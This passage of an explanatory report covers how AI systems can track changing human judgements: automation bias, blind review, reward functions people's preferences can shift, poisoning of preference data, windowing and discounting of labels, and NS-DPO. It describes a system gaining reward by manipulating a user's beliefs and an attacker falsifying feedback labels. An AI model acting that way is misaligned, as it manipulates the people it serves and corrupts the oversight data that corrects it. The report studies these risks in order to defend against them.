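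*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives the main argument for following the latest judgement. Values change with culture, generations and circumstances, so a system tied closely to people's past preferences fits them less and less well. The argument is most convincing when people decide only for themselves. Someone who now prefers short letters shouldn't keep getting long ones because she liked them two years ago. But the latest judgement may also differ because the person was tired that week, or because the system itself caused the change.

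The case for following the earlier judgement is strongest when the people who made it had more time or more complete information. Consistency is another reason to follow it, since two claimants with the same excuse can reasonably expect the same answer even if they apply a year apart. But a judgement is not better merely because it is older. If the 2026 caseworkers considered the postal strikes carefully, an office that kept to the 2024 standard would refuse 200 people whom its own staff think it should accept.

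A third position is that the system should follow the judgements people endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assesses a whole course of events from the person's point of view at a later time T. The result is poor if she would then prefer a readily available alternative, and good if she still endorses what happened. This allows for people later regretting choices that felt right at the time, or being glad they made choices that required sacrifice. In the benefits office, caseworkers could wait until the backlog has gone in January and then review their lenient December decisions.

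The answer depends on the choice of T. A caseworker might regret a decision after a month and approve of it again after a year. *Constructive Alignment* uses a single fixed time for simplicity and mentions two alternatives, endorsement over a period and a weighted total of later regrets. It acknowledges that deciding how to ask people what they endorse also involves value judgements. Most participants in Wu's experiment defended a choice they hadn't made, so an office that shows caseworkers an old decision and asks whether they stand by it may get a "yes" too easily. It would learn more by showing them the same file with both possible decisions and the arguments for each.

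All three positions assume that the judgement that counts belongs to the people who supplied the labels. In a public office that may be wrong, because caseworkers apply a standard on behalf of others. If an appeal court rules that a postal strike is a reasonable excuse, the system should follow the ruling even if every caseworker disagrees on reflection. In medicine, too, doctors' judgement may not be the only one that counts. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists preferred to leave the social side of transplant decisions to policymakers. They also cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different allocation policies. A system that learned only from doctors would follow the doctors' preferences over those of the other groups.

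Deferring to whoever has authority doesn't always settle which judgements the system should follow. The user of a personal assistant is normally the authority on her own preferences, so deferring to her doesn't help the assistant choose between her earlier and later judgements. Even in an office, the people in charge may not know that practice has changed, and a rule that requires a "reasonable excuse" doesn't determine whether 40% or 60% of late claims should pass. Someone has to show them examples of claims that caseworkers refused in 2024 and would accept now, and explain the caseworkers' reasons. They can then adopt or reject the new practice and record the decision in writing, with a date, so that the caseworkers and the system apply the same standard.

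## What if the system or an attacker caused the change?

So far, this report has treated a caseworker's new decision as evidence of the standard that caseworkers now hold. That is justified only if she decided independently and honestly. She may instead have copied the system's recommendation, or years of working with the system may have shaped what she considers reasonable. If a system learns from public feedback, an attacker may also send it false judgements.

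### Reviewers who copy the recommendation

Suppose the office shows caseworkers the system's decision alongside each file they audit. Judging alone, they would disagree with 10% of the decisions, but they go along with half of those, so the office observes 5% disagreement. Then their standard changes, and judging alone they would disagree with 20%. But after years of mostly sound recommendations, they now go along with three-quarters of the decisions they would otherwise reject, so the office still observes 5% disagreement.

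| Per 1,000 audited claims | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers would disagree if they judged alone | 100 | 200 |
| They go along with the system anyway | 50 (50%) | 150 (75%) |
| Disagreements the office observes | 50 | 50 |

The observed rate is 5% in both periods, so a CUSUM chart, DDM or any other monitor of this rate has no change to detect. Retraining on these labels wouldn't help much either, because 150 of every 1,000 now record a caseworker's agreement with a decision she would have rejected on her own.

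Researchers call this habit *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It notes that how strong the bias is seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

People miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and included deliberate errors. Participants corrected 82% of wrongly copied numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the definitions on the screen to see that a number was wrong. The gap is large, although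 these figures come from only a few tables.

Errors caused by a changed standard are the hardest to catch, because the decision looks normal and is wrong only under a rule that the reviewer has to remember and apply. Suppose 10% of the system's decisions contain plain mistakes, and a new rule makes another 10% wrong. At these rates, caseworkers would flag 8.2% of decisions before the change and 11.3% after it. The share of errors they miss would rise from 18% to 43.5%, even though they are just as attentive. With the threshold used earlier, a CUSUM chart would need about 1,600 labels to detect the rise in flagged decisions, compared with 207 for a rise from 10% to 20%.

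Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when the form required them to enter the right number after each rejection. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy didn't suffer. An office that starts requiring a written reason for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides, whether or not the standard has changed. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Showing three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that people quickly adjust their trust to a system's record.

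Those suggestions were for questions with right answers, but suggestions can have a stronger influence on judgements that depend on interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five online workers label 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older language model, and others saw no suggestions.

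| | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels stayed the same, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the labels given by the people who were supposed to be checking it. The number of excerpts they labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The second row also undermines a test recommended earlier, in which two caseworkers judge the same claims and their agreement is taken as a sign of a shared new standard. People who have all seen the same recommendation will agree whether or not they share a standard. A second model isn't a good substitute for an independent person, at least in this task. Llama,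 another language model, matched GPT-4's labels more closely (0.62) than either model matched people who worked alone.

Wrong AI suggestions can also sway trained professionals. The 2026 paper *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. It reports that inexperienced readers normally rated 79.7% of cases correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

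However, people can agree with a wrong answer without copying it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became a wrong one. Pathologists working alone had been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so at least 31% of those correct diagnoses became wrong with the AI.

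*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Experienced caseworkers may therefore copy the system less than crowd workers do, but an office can't assume they copy it at a constant rate.

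### Judging before seeing the answer

The remedy is *blind review*. The caseworker reads the file and records her own decision without seeing the system's decision, score, highlighted passages or draft letter. The office can then show her the recommendation and let her reconsider, as long as it keeps both answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this order with medical experts who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. With only the final answers recorded, those 38 would have looked like independent agreement with the AI.

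Blind review also lets the office measure how much disagreement its caseworkers suppress. It can assign half the audit claims at random to blind review and show caseworkers the system's recommendation on the rest. If caseworkers disagree with the system on 20% of the blind claims and 5% of the others, seeing the recommendation removes 1 − 5/20 = 75% of disagreements.

Some of those lost disagreements were the caseworker's mistakes, which the recommendation helped her notice. In the lung study, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help, and accuracy got worse in only 32. The assisted decision may therefore be better for the claimant, even though the blind decision is the better label. Keeping both need not take much extra time, since Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved none. People took 54 seconds per excerpt working alone and 66 to 79 with GPT-4's suggestions,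 although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Hiding the system's recommendation on one claim doesn't undo the effect of the thousands of recommendations a caseworker has already seen. If the system has always refused late claims when the claimant blames the post, she may have come to see refusal as the normal standard, and she will then apply it in blind review too.

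### Systems that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as the world:

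probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can score well for the person as she is now and badly for the person she becomes. The system maximises the total reward over all steps, and the designer has to choose which reward functions to use in that total.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100. The first one turns him into a believer, who scores each showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three showings are worth −300 to the original Bob and +300 to the believer. If each showing counts as Bob feels at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

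| Objective | Whose scores count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Converting Bob pays off from the third showing |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Converting Bob pays off at once |
| Initial reward | The person as she starts out | Blocks later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
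| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave her development unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Tricks that work immediately still pay |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction | One dissenting version can block a useful change |

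Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, but it can still keep him believing in conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. Retraining may not help, since he asks for more each time the designers ask him. His labels never look out of date, because the system keeps his preferences consistent with them.

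A system that optimises the initial reward can also lead someone to lose the preferences that reward is meant to serve. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system encourages him, as he wants at first, but life as a poet makes him hate poetry. The system should keep him writing according to his original scores, but he now scores every further step at −10. A privileged reward has the same weakness if the designer treats Derek's original preferences as the correct ones.

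The last objective allows influence only if every version of the person would accept the result. This rule would protect both Bob and Derek from harm, but it would also block some changes that people later welcome. Suppose the office's system showed caseworkers evidence about postal delays they had overlooked, and they began to accept more late claims. Those extra approvals are mistakes by the caseworkers' old standard, so the rule would forbid the system's help.

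Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead can still choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. Planning further ahead takes that lost trust into account, but it also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a person has two cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that, over a long enough period, real-time reward favours influence whenever the changed person can give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever would.

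These small invented examples show what a system would gain from influencing people, but not how often deployed systems do it. They also can't show which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. With the same numbers, Bob could be a pupil who dislikes his first music lesson and later loves playing.

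Their definition of influence does suggest a way to measure it. A system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. The office could estimate that difference by having a randomly chosen group of caseworkers work without the system for a year or two. Suppose both groups accepted 40% of late claims at the start. If the group without the system now accepts 50% and the group with it accepts 60%, about half of the 20-point rise among the system's users came from elsewhere, such as the postal strikes. Re-judging old claims would show the whole rise but not its cause. The groups would have to sit apart, because caseworkers who talk to each other would spread the system's influence to the comparison group.

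### New preference or less attention?

Programming assistants give some evidence of how people's approval changes as they use a system. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

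Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, partly because experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But the interruption rate would rise even if experienced users watched no more closely, because people who have switched off the permission prompts can no longer stop the assistant by refusing permission and have to interrupt it instead. People who disliked the assistant may also have left before they reached 750 sessions, and some users may have wanted automatic approval all along but taken time to find the setting.

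Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, more direct test of attention, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The fall probably doesn't reflect a new preference, because people are unlikely to start favouring dangerous commands within an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

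The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is consistent with ordinary use, in which users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant proposed. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little on its own, but the rejection rate for plans shows that users of the same product can give considered answers to more substantial questions.

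Both explanations can be true of the same person. Switching on automatic approval is a deliberate choice and may show that she is now willing to delegate, but it doesn't show that she approves of each command that follows. A system that learned from individual clicks late in a session would record about 95% of dangerous commands as acceptable. 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, after which the system gets fewer judgements from them or none.

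The benefits office could tell the two apart as the testers' study did, by occasionally attaching a plainly wrong recommendation to a claim and checking whether the caseworker rejects it. It would have to correct the claim before anyone acted on it. If caseworkers catch the wrong recommendations but accept more of the system's ordinary decisions, they may really have changed their standard. If they miss the wrong recommendations, their approvals aren't reliable labels.

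### False judgements

Developers tune some language models on people's choices between answers, so an attacker who falsifies those choices can change how a model behaves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how many recorded choices an attacker would have to reverse to push a model towards a behaviour they want. For a simplified class of models, the paper proves that the minimum number grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data count against that behaviour. It also cites an earlier finding by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who instead adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

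Both results are somewhat reassuring about large changes to large datasets. But a lower bound shows only that fewer labels than the bound can't cause the change, and a small change may need very few. The protection also depends on the data the system learns from, so an office that has 100,000 labels in its archive but retrains on the latest 500 gets only the protection that 500 labels provide.

A simple example shows the resulting conflict. Suppose the system estimates the acceptance rate for late claims by averaging its most recent labels, and the rate has been 40%. The table compares two ways of raising the estimate to 50%. In the first, caseworkers' true rate rises to 60% and new labels gradually replace the old ones. In the second, caseworkers keep the same standard, but someone replaces honest labels with false approvals.

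| Labels in the average | Honest new labels needed | False approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 |

A system that averages 100 labels follows a real change a hundred times faster than one that averages 10,000, but a hundredth as many false labels can mislead it. In every row, one false label moves the average as far as three honest ones, because all the false labels are approvals while the honest ones are a mixture. Changing the length of the average can't improve that ratio, and more refined ways of weighting recent labels can't either unless they use other information about which labels to trust.

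A record of who gave each label provides such information. If the office divides audit claims at random among 40 caseworkers, one dishonest caseworker supplies 2.5% of the labels and can raise the estimate by at most 1.5 points, however long a period the average covers. She would also stand out, because colleagues who judged the same claims would disagree with her. An online service that accepts ratings from anyone has no such limit if one person can open hundreds of accounts.

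Limiting each person's influence can slow the response to a real change when only a few people have seen it. Three specialists who handle all the claims from delivery workers may notice a new kind of payslip months before anyone else, and a rule that discounts small groups would delay their correction too. To reduce this delay, the office can let a few labels trigger a check quickly but require blind judgements from other caseworkers before it retrains the system. For a public service, a random sample of identified users can provide the same check. If the open ratings shift sharply and the sample doesn't, the likely cause is a change in who is sending ratings, because of either a coordinated campaign or a new group of users.

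## How should old and new judgements be combined?

Once an office has decided that its system should follow a new standard, it has to choose which labels to train on. The benefits office has thousands of old labels, but caseworkers have since changed the standard they used for them. It may have only a hundred labels that follow the new standard, so an estimate based on those alone could be far off by chance.

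A mixture is often better than either. Suppose the office wants to know what share of late claims caseworkers now accept. The archive is so large that its estimate has almost no chance error, but in the office's experience the rate moves by about 5 percentage points, up or down, between one review and the next. A hundred new labels give an estimate with a standard error of 5 points. Each estimate is typically 5 points off, but their average is only about 3.5 points off, because the two errors are unrelated and partly cancel. In general, the best weight for the old estimate is

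weight = v / (v + b²)

where v is the squared standard error of the new estimate and b is the typical size of the change. With 1,000 new labels instead of 100, the weight of the old estimate falls from 50% to 9%.

### How far back to look

That formula treats all the archived labels alike. If the standard keeps shifting slightly, last month's labels are nearly right and the oldest may be useless. A simple response is a *sliding window*, which averages only the latest n labels.

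If the acceptance rate moves by δ with each new label, the average over a window of the last n labels lags behind the current rate by δn/2, because a label in the window is typically n/2 labels old. This average also has a sampling variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single label.

expected squared error = σ²/n + (δn/2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −σ²/n² + δ²n/2 = 0, and therefore

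n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

A yes-or-no label has its highest variance, 0.25, when the rate of yes labels is 50%. At that variance, if the rate moves by one percentage point per 100 labels, δ is 0.0001 and the best window is about 370 labels.

| Labels in the window | Chance error (points) | Lag (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 370 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
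| 700 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The office needs only a rough estimate of the drift's speed, because any window of 200 to 700 labels keeps the typical error at 4 points or less. Getting the error well below 3 points, however, takes many more labels. If the office collects labels twice as fast, the rate moves half as far per label, but the typical error falls only to 2.5 points. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many if the standard were stable.

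Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, derive the same cube-root rule for steady drift in linear regression. They argue that many earlier guarantees lead to windows that are too short. Those guarantees add the drift itself, rather than its square, to the squared chance error, which overstates the effect of a small drift. For the benefits office, the older approach would mean minimising σ²/n + δn/2, which would keep only about 70 labels and leave a typical error of 6 points.

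Some changes are no reason to discard old judgements. Brock and Nagler show that the full history remains useful if only the noise in the judgements changes, for example if essay graders become more erratic but their average mark for a given essay stays the same. The full history also remains useful if only the case mix changes, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the standard. If it isn't, the best-fitting model depends on which cases are common, so including old judgements from a different mix can still make the model fit current cases worse.

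### Windows, discounts and restarts

*Exponential discounting* keeps every label but gives older ones less weight. The latest label has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is slightly below 1. Under steady drift, a discounted average with γ = 0.9946 has the same chance error and the same lag as a window of 370 labels, so the two are equally accurate.

The two methods differ from each other and from a third, the *restart*, when the standard changes abruptly. In a restart, the office uses all its labels until an alarm, then drops those from before the change, much as DDM and ADWIN do. Suppose the acceptance rate for late claims jumps from 40% to 60% and the office has 5,000 earlier labels. By the earlier formula, a CUSUM chart set for this jump raises an alarm after about 114 labels. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, assuming the office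 then dates the change correctly.

| Labels since the change | Window of 370 | Discounting | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 19.6 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Discounting responds fastest at first because it favours the newest labels, but the old ones always keep a little weight. The restart does worst until the alarm, then does best and keeps improving for as long as the new standard lasts.

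Restarting after a false alarm discards labels that are still valid. After a hundred new labels, the office's estimate would have a standard error of 5 points, compared with 0.7 from the full archive. Restarts also do little about drift that is too slow to trigger an alarm. None of the three methods suits a standard that returns every December. A short window or a steep discount also gives more influence to each recent label, including careless and dishonest ones.

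### Discounting people's choices between answers

Son and colleagues apply discounting to language models that developers tune on people's choices between answers. They start from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that doesn't need a separate scoring model. DPO derives an answer's score from how much more likely tuning has made it:

score = τ × ln(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original model)

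The constant τ controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original. These scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The new version, NS-DPO (for "non-stationary"), discounts each choice by its age:

penalty = −γ^age × ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

A choice's age is the number of time steps, such as months, between it and the latest step in the data. If γ is 0.95, a choice counts half as much after 13.5 steps, and if γ is 1, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. The method estimates only the current scores and gives older choices less weight as evidence about them.

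In the earlier example of the two refusal letters, the short letter's share of choices fell from 69% to 40% in two years, but pooling equal numbers of old and new choices still put it ahead with 55%. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, a choice from 24 months ago has a weight of 0.29, which lowers the short letter's pooled share to 47%. This correctly puts the long letter ahead, but the estimate is still about 7 points above the current 40%.

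Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on *regret*, the gap in expected score between the trained model and the best model for current preferences. For a simplified class of models, the limit grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of choices. If the total drift is fixed, halving the limit takes 16 times as many choices, whereas standard methods need four times as many when preferences are stable. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, the total drift grows with the data and the limit doesn't shrink.

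The proof uses a γ that depends on the total drift, which the developer has to know in advance, but the exact value may not matter much. In a simulation with 100 time steps, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. The theoretical formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this amount of drift, but NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The choice of length mattered more for a sliding window, which worked best with 33 steps, the period since preferences had settled, and got worse when it included data from the period of change.

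The researchers then tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, on data with artificial drift. In one test, the labels shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. With NS-DPO, the model's rankings matched the final country's answers on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the model's input made little difference. In another test, the labels shifted gradually from those of a program that scores helpfulness to those of one that scores safety, and NS-DPO's advantage exceeded 10 percentage points.

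NS-DPO's largest gains over ordinary DPO, up to 20 points, came when the labels switched abruptly from one scoring program to another late in the data. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels follow the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives the new labels about 65% of the total weight. The two methods performed about equally well when 70% or fewer of the labels differed between the two programs. They also performed equally well when preferences didn't change, so discounting older labels didn't hurt performance in that test.

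The researchers simulated all this drift, so they knew when it happened. For the data on helpfulness and safety, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which an office with real caseworkers might not know. The tests show that discounting works when old and new labels conflict sharply, but not how often people's preferences change in that way, or by how much.

Later work has not closed this gap. Zhang (2025), in *ARF-RLHF*, uses *experience replay*, in which each training step uses either new feedback or an older stored label, chosen at random in a fixed ratio. This protects the model from forgetting when new feedback is scarce. But Zhang, too, simulated changing preferences, by switching datasets every 500 steps.

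Records of real behaviour become less useful as they age. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained a recommendation model on people's activity before 2022. The model kept 97% of its initial performance after a week but only 63% to 73% after three years, depending on the measure. Part of that decline may be due to new products rather than new tastes.

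People's tastes also may not change steadily in one direction. *MEMOIR* (2026) tested a recommendation method on Amazon reviews and found that the gains were concentrated among the users whose tastes had changed most and those whose tastes had changed least. This may be because the method assumes a consistent direction of change and so may not help people whose tastes swing back and forth, but the paper leaves that explanation for future tests. Discounting older judgements could have the same weakness.

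In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked the same people again and found that errors grew for the least stable participants. This is a reason to favour recent answers, but it doesn't show how much less weight older answers should get.

### Corrections that need few labels

Retraining may be unnecessary if caseworkers still rank claims in the same order and have only become stricter or more lenient. The office can then correct the system's output without changing the model.

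The simplest corrections each require only one number. If the system approves claims that score at least 50% and caseworkers have become stricter about every kind of claim, the office could raise the threshold to 60%. If the system gives marks instead of yes-or-no decisions, the office can add a fixed *offset* to every mark.

To fit a new scale, the office needs at least two numbers. It multiplies each score by the first and adds the second. This can correct a system that is too generous to weak cases and too harsh on strong ones. New York's pretrial agency made a more detailed correction of this kind when it updated the return rate for each range of scores but kept the same factors.

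Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how few human judgements such corrections need. In the study, 12 language models from four companies marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Human evaluators on essay-correction websites had already marked the same essays. One model's average mark was 30 points above the human average, and another's was 189 points below it. But their correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant gap does not affect correlation.

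Sunkavalli then estimated each model's offset from a few human-marked essays and tested the correction on 400 others, repeating this with 200 random splits. The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over the 12 models.

| Correction | Human-marked essays used | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| New scale (multiply and add) | 100 | 154 |
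| Matching the whole distribution of marks | 100 | 178 |

Estimating the offset from ten essays achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did. After correction, a model and a human still differ by about 160 points on a typical essay, so an offset estimated from n essays has a standard error of 160/√n, or 51 points for ten essays. Because errors combine by their squares, those 51 points raise the total error only from 160 to 168. The same calculation gives 163 for 30 essays and 161 for 100, close to what Sunkavalli found. Thousands more essays would hardly help, because the remaining error comes from disagreements about individual essays.

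The more flexible corrections need more data. With 100 essays, Sunkavalli couldn't reliably separate the new scale from the simple offset. Matching the whole distribution did worse than either because it fitted noise in the small sample.

These gaps were between models and people, and no human standard had changed. But if all examiners became 50 marks stricter, an existing system would be 50 marks too generous, and the same correction would apply. The study also includes a case closer to a changed standard, in which the provider's newer version of a model marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than the older version. Re-estimating the offset from 100 essays removed this difference almost entirely, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. An office that updates its own system should therefore re-estimate the offset.

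Correcting a model's average mark can still leave many decisions wrong. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models failed 56% of all essays even though the human marks would have passed them. The offset cut this to 10%, but the model now passed another 16% that the human marks would have failed, so it still got 26% of all essays wrong.

### When only some cases have changed

An offset can also make some judgements worse. On average, the 12 models marked the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Adding the average offset of about 88 points would bring the strongest essays closer to the human marks but put the weakest 150 points above them. These figures exaggerate the pattern, because some essays count as weak only because an evaluator marked them too low. Using two separate human marks for each English essay,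 Sunkavalli found the same pattern on two of four writing tasks, no pattern on one and the reverse on the fourth.

The problem is clearer with the benefits office's new rule about payslips. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims, 120 have only an employer's letter, and the system approves all of them along with 700 others. Caseworkers now refuse 114 of the 120 but judge everything else as before, so the system makes 114 mistakes. The office sees that the system approves 820 claims and caseworkers only 706, so it raises the threshold until the system approves 706 too. But the system gives letter-only claims scores of about 97%, so the higher threshold removes 114 of the other approvals, which have lower scores. The system's approval rate now matches the caseworkers', but it makes 228 mistakes, twice as many as before.

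To correct the letter-only claims separately, the office needs labels from that group. These claims make up 12% of the total, so a random sample needs about 250 claims to include 30 of them. For a group that makes up 1% of claims, it would need about 3,000. If the office knows from a circular which claims have changed, it can select 30 of those for caseworkers to judge. Otherwise it has to search for the change across many possible groups, each of which needs enough labels of its own.

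Retraining the whole model can reveal such a change, but it requires estimating many coefficients at once. In Brock and Nagler's analysis, the squared chance error grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. Under steady drift, a model with 27 coefficients needs a window roughly three times as long as a model with one, and its typical error is roughly three times as large. The office could therefore learn how to rank claims from a long history and estimate the overall strictness from a short one, as long as the ranking changes more slowly than the strictness.

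Another possibility is to forget only the part of the old evidence that has become wrong. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones hasn't stopped caring whether they are accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a program that chooses which language model's answer to show each user and learns from the user's rating. For each combination of features, it tracks how uncertain its prediction is. When a rating differs from the prediction by more than the user's recent average, the program increases its uncertainty, but only for the features of that answer:

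new uncertainty = old uncertainty + η × error²

Here uncertainty is a variance, and η controls how fast the program discounts old ratings. Suppose the program has the equivalent of 100 ratings about length and another 100 about formality, so each variance is 0.01. A user then rates an answer that is unusual only in its length, and the rating differs from the program's prediction by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If η is 1, the variance for length rises to 0.17, equivalent to about six ratings. The evidence about formality stays at 100 ratings. Halving the weight of all the old evidence would have left the equivalent of 50 ratings for each.

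Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the program on PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings described earlier, after artificially changing some users' preferences. When preferences changed moderately, it scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that used windows or discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

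The program reacts after a single surprising rating, so it can't distinguish a changed preference from a careless answer. It increased its uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, which is probably far more often than people's tastes change. The mistake does little harm in a chatbot, because the program only tries some different answers for a while. Experimenting this way with people's benefit payments would be much harder to justify. For a known change, removing only the affected labels, as described earlier, has the same advantage.

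If the office isn't sure which repair it needs, it can test several on recent labels it held back from training. Brock and Nagler note that choosing weights from data requires further assumptions, for instance that the recent past resembles the near future. The test also needs enough labels to tell the repairs apart. If an offset and a retrained model give different decisions on 10% of claims, a test on 100 labels measures the difference between their error rates with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. It will reliably identify the better one only if those rates differ by well over 6 points.

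## How often should the system ask, and what may it decide alone meanwhile?

Offsets, discounting and retraining all depend on recent human judgements, and each judgement takes somebody's time. Many systems save that time by asking a person only when the system is unsure. This works only while people keep the same standard, because the system's confidence comes from the old labels. The benefits office's system is confident about claims supported only by an employer's letter, so it never asks about them.

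### Confidently wrong

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Princeton, examines this failure in AI agents that do household tasks or shop for a user. The agent keeps short written notes on each user's preferences. When a user makes a vague request, such as for a favourite drink, the agent searches its notes and asks a question if it finds nothing relevant. It then acts, and the user can correct it afterwards. In the paper's example, the agent has noted that Kate likes tea when she is sleepy. If her preference changes to coffee, the agent still finds the note about tea and brings tea without asking. It learns of the change only if she corrects it.

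The researchers prove how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the right one switches once, at a random moment during T tasks. An agent that neither asks nor learns from corrections behaves the same way whenever the switch happens. By task t, the switch has happened with probability t/T. Whichever action the agent chooses is therefore wrong with a probability of at least t/T or 1 − t/T, whichever is smaller. Adding these up over all the tasks gives

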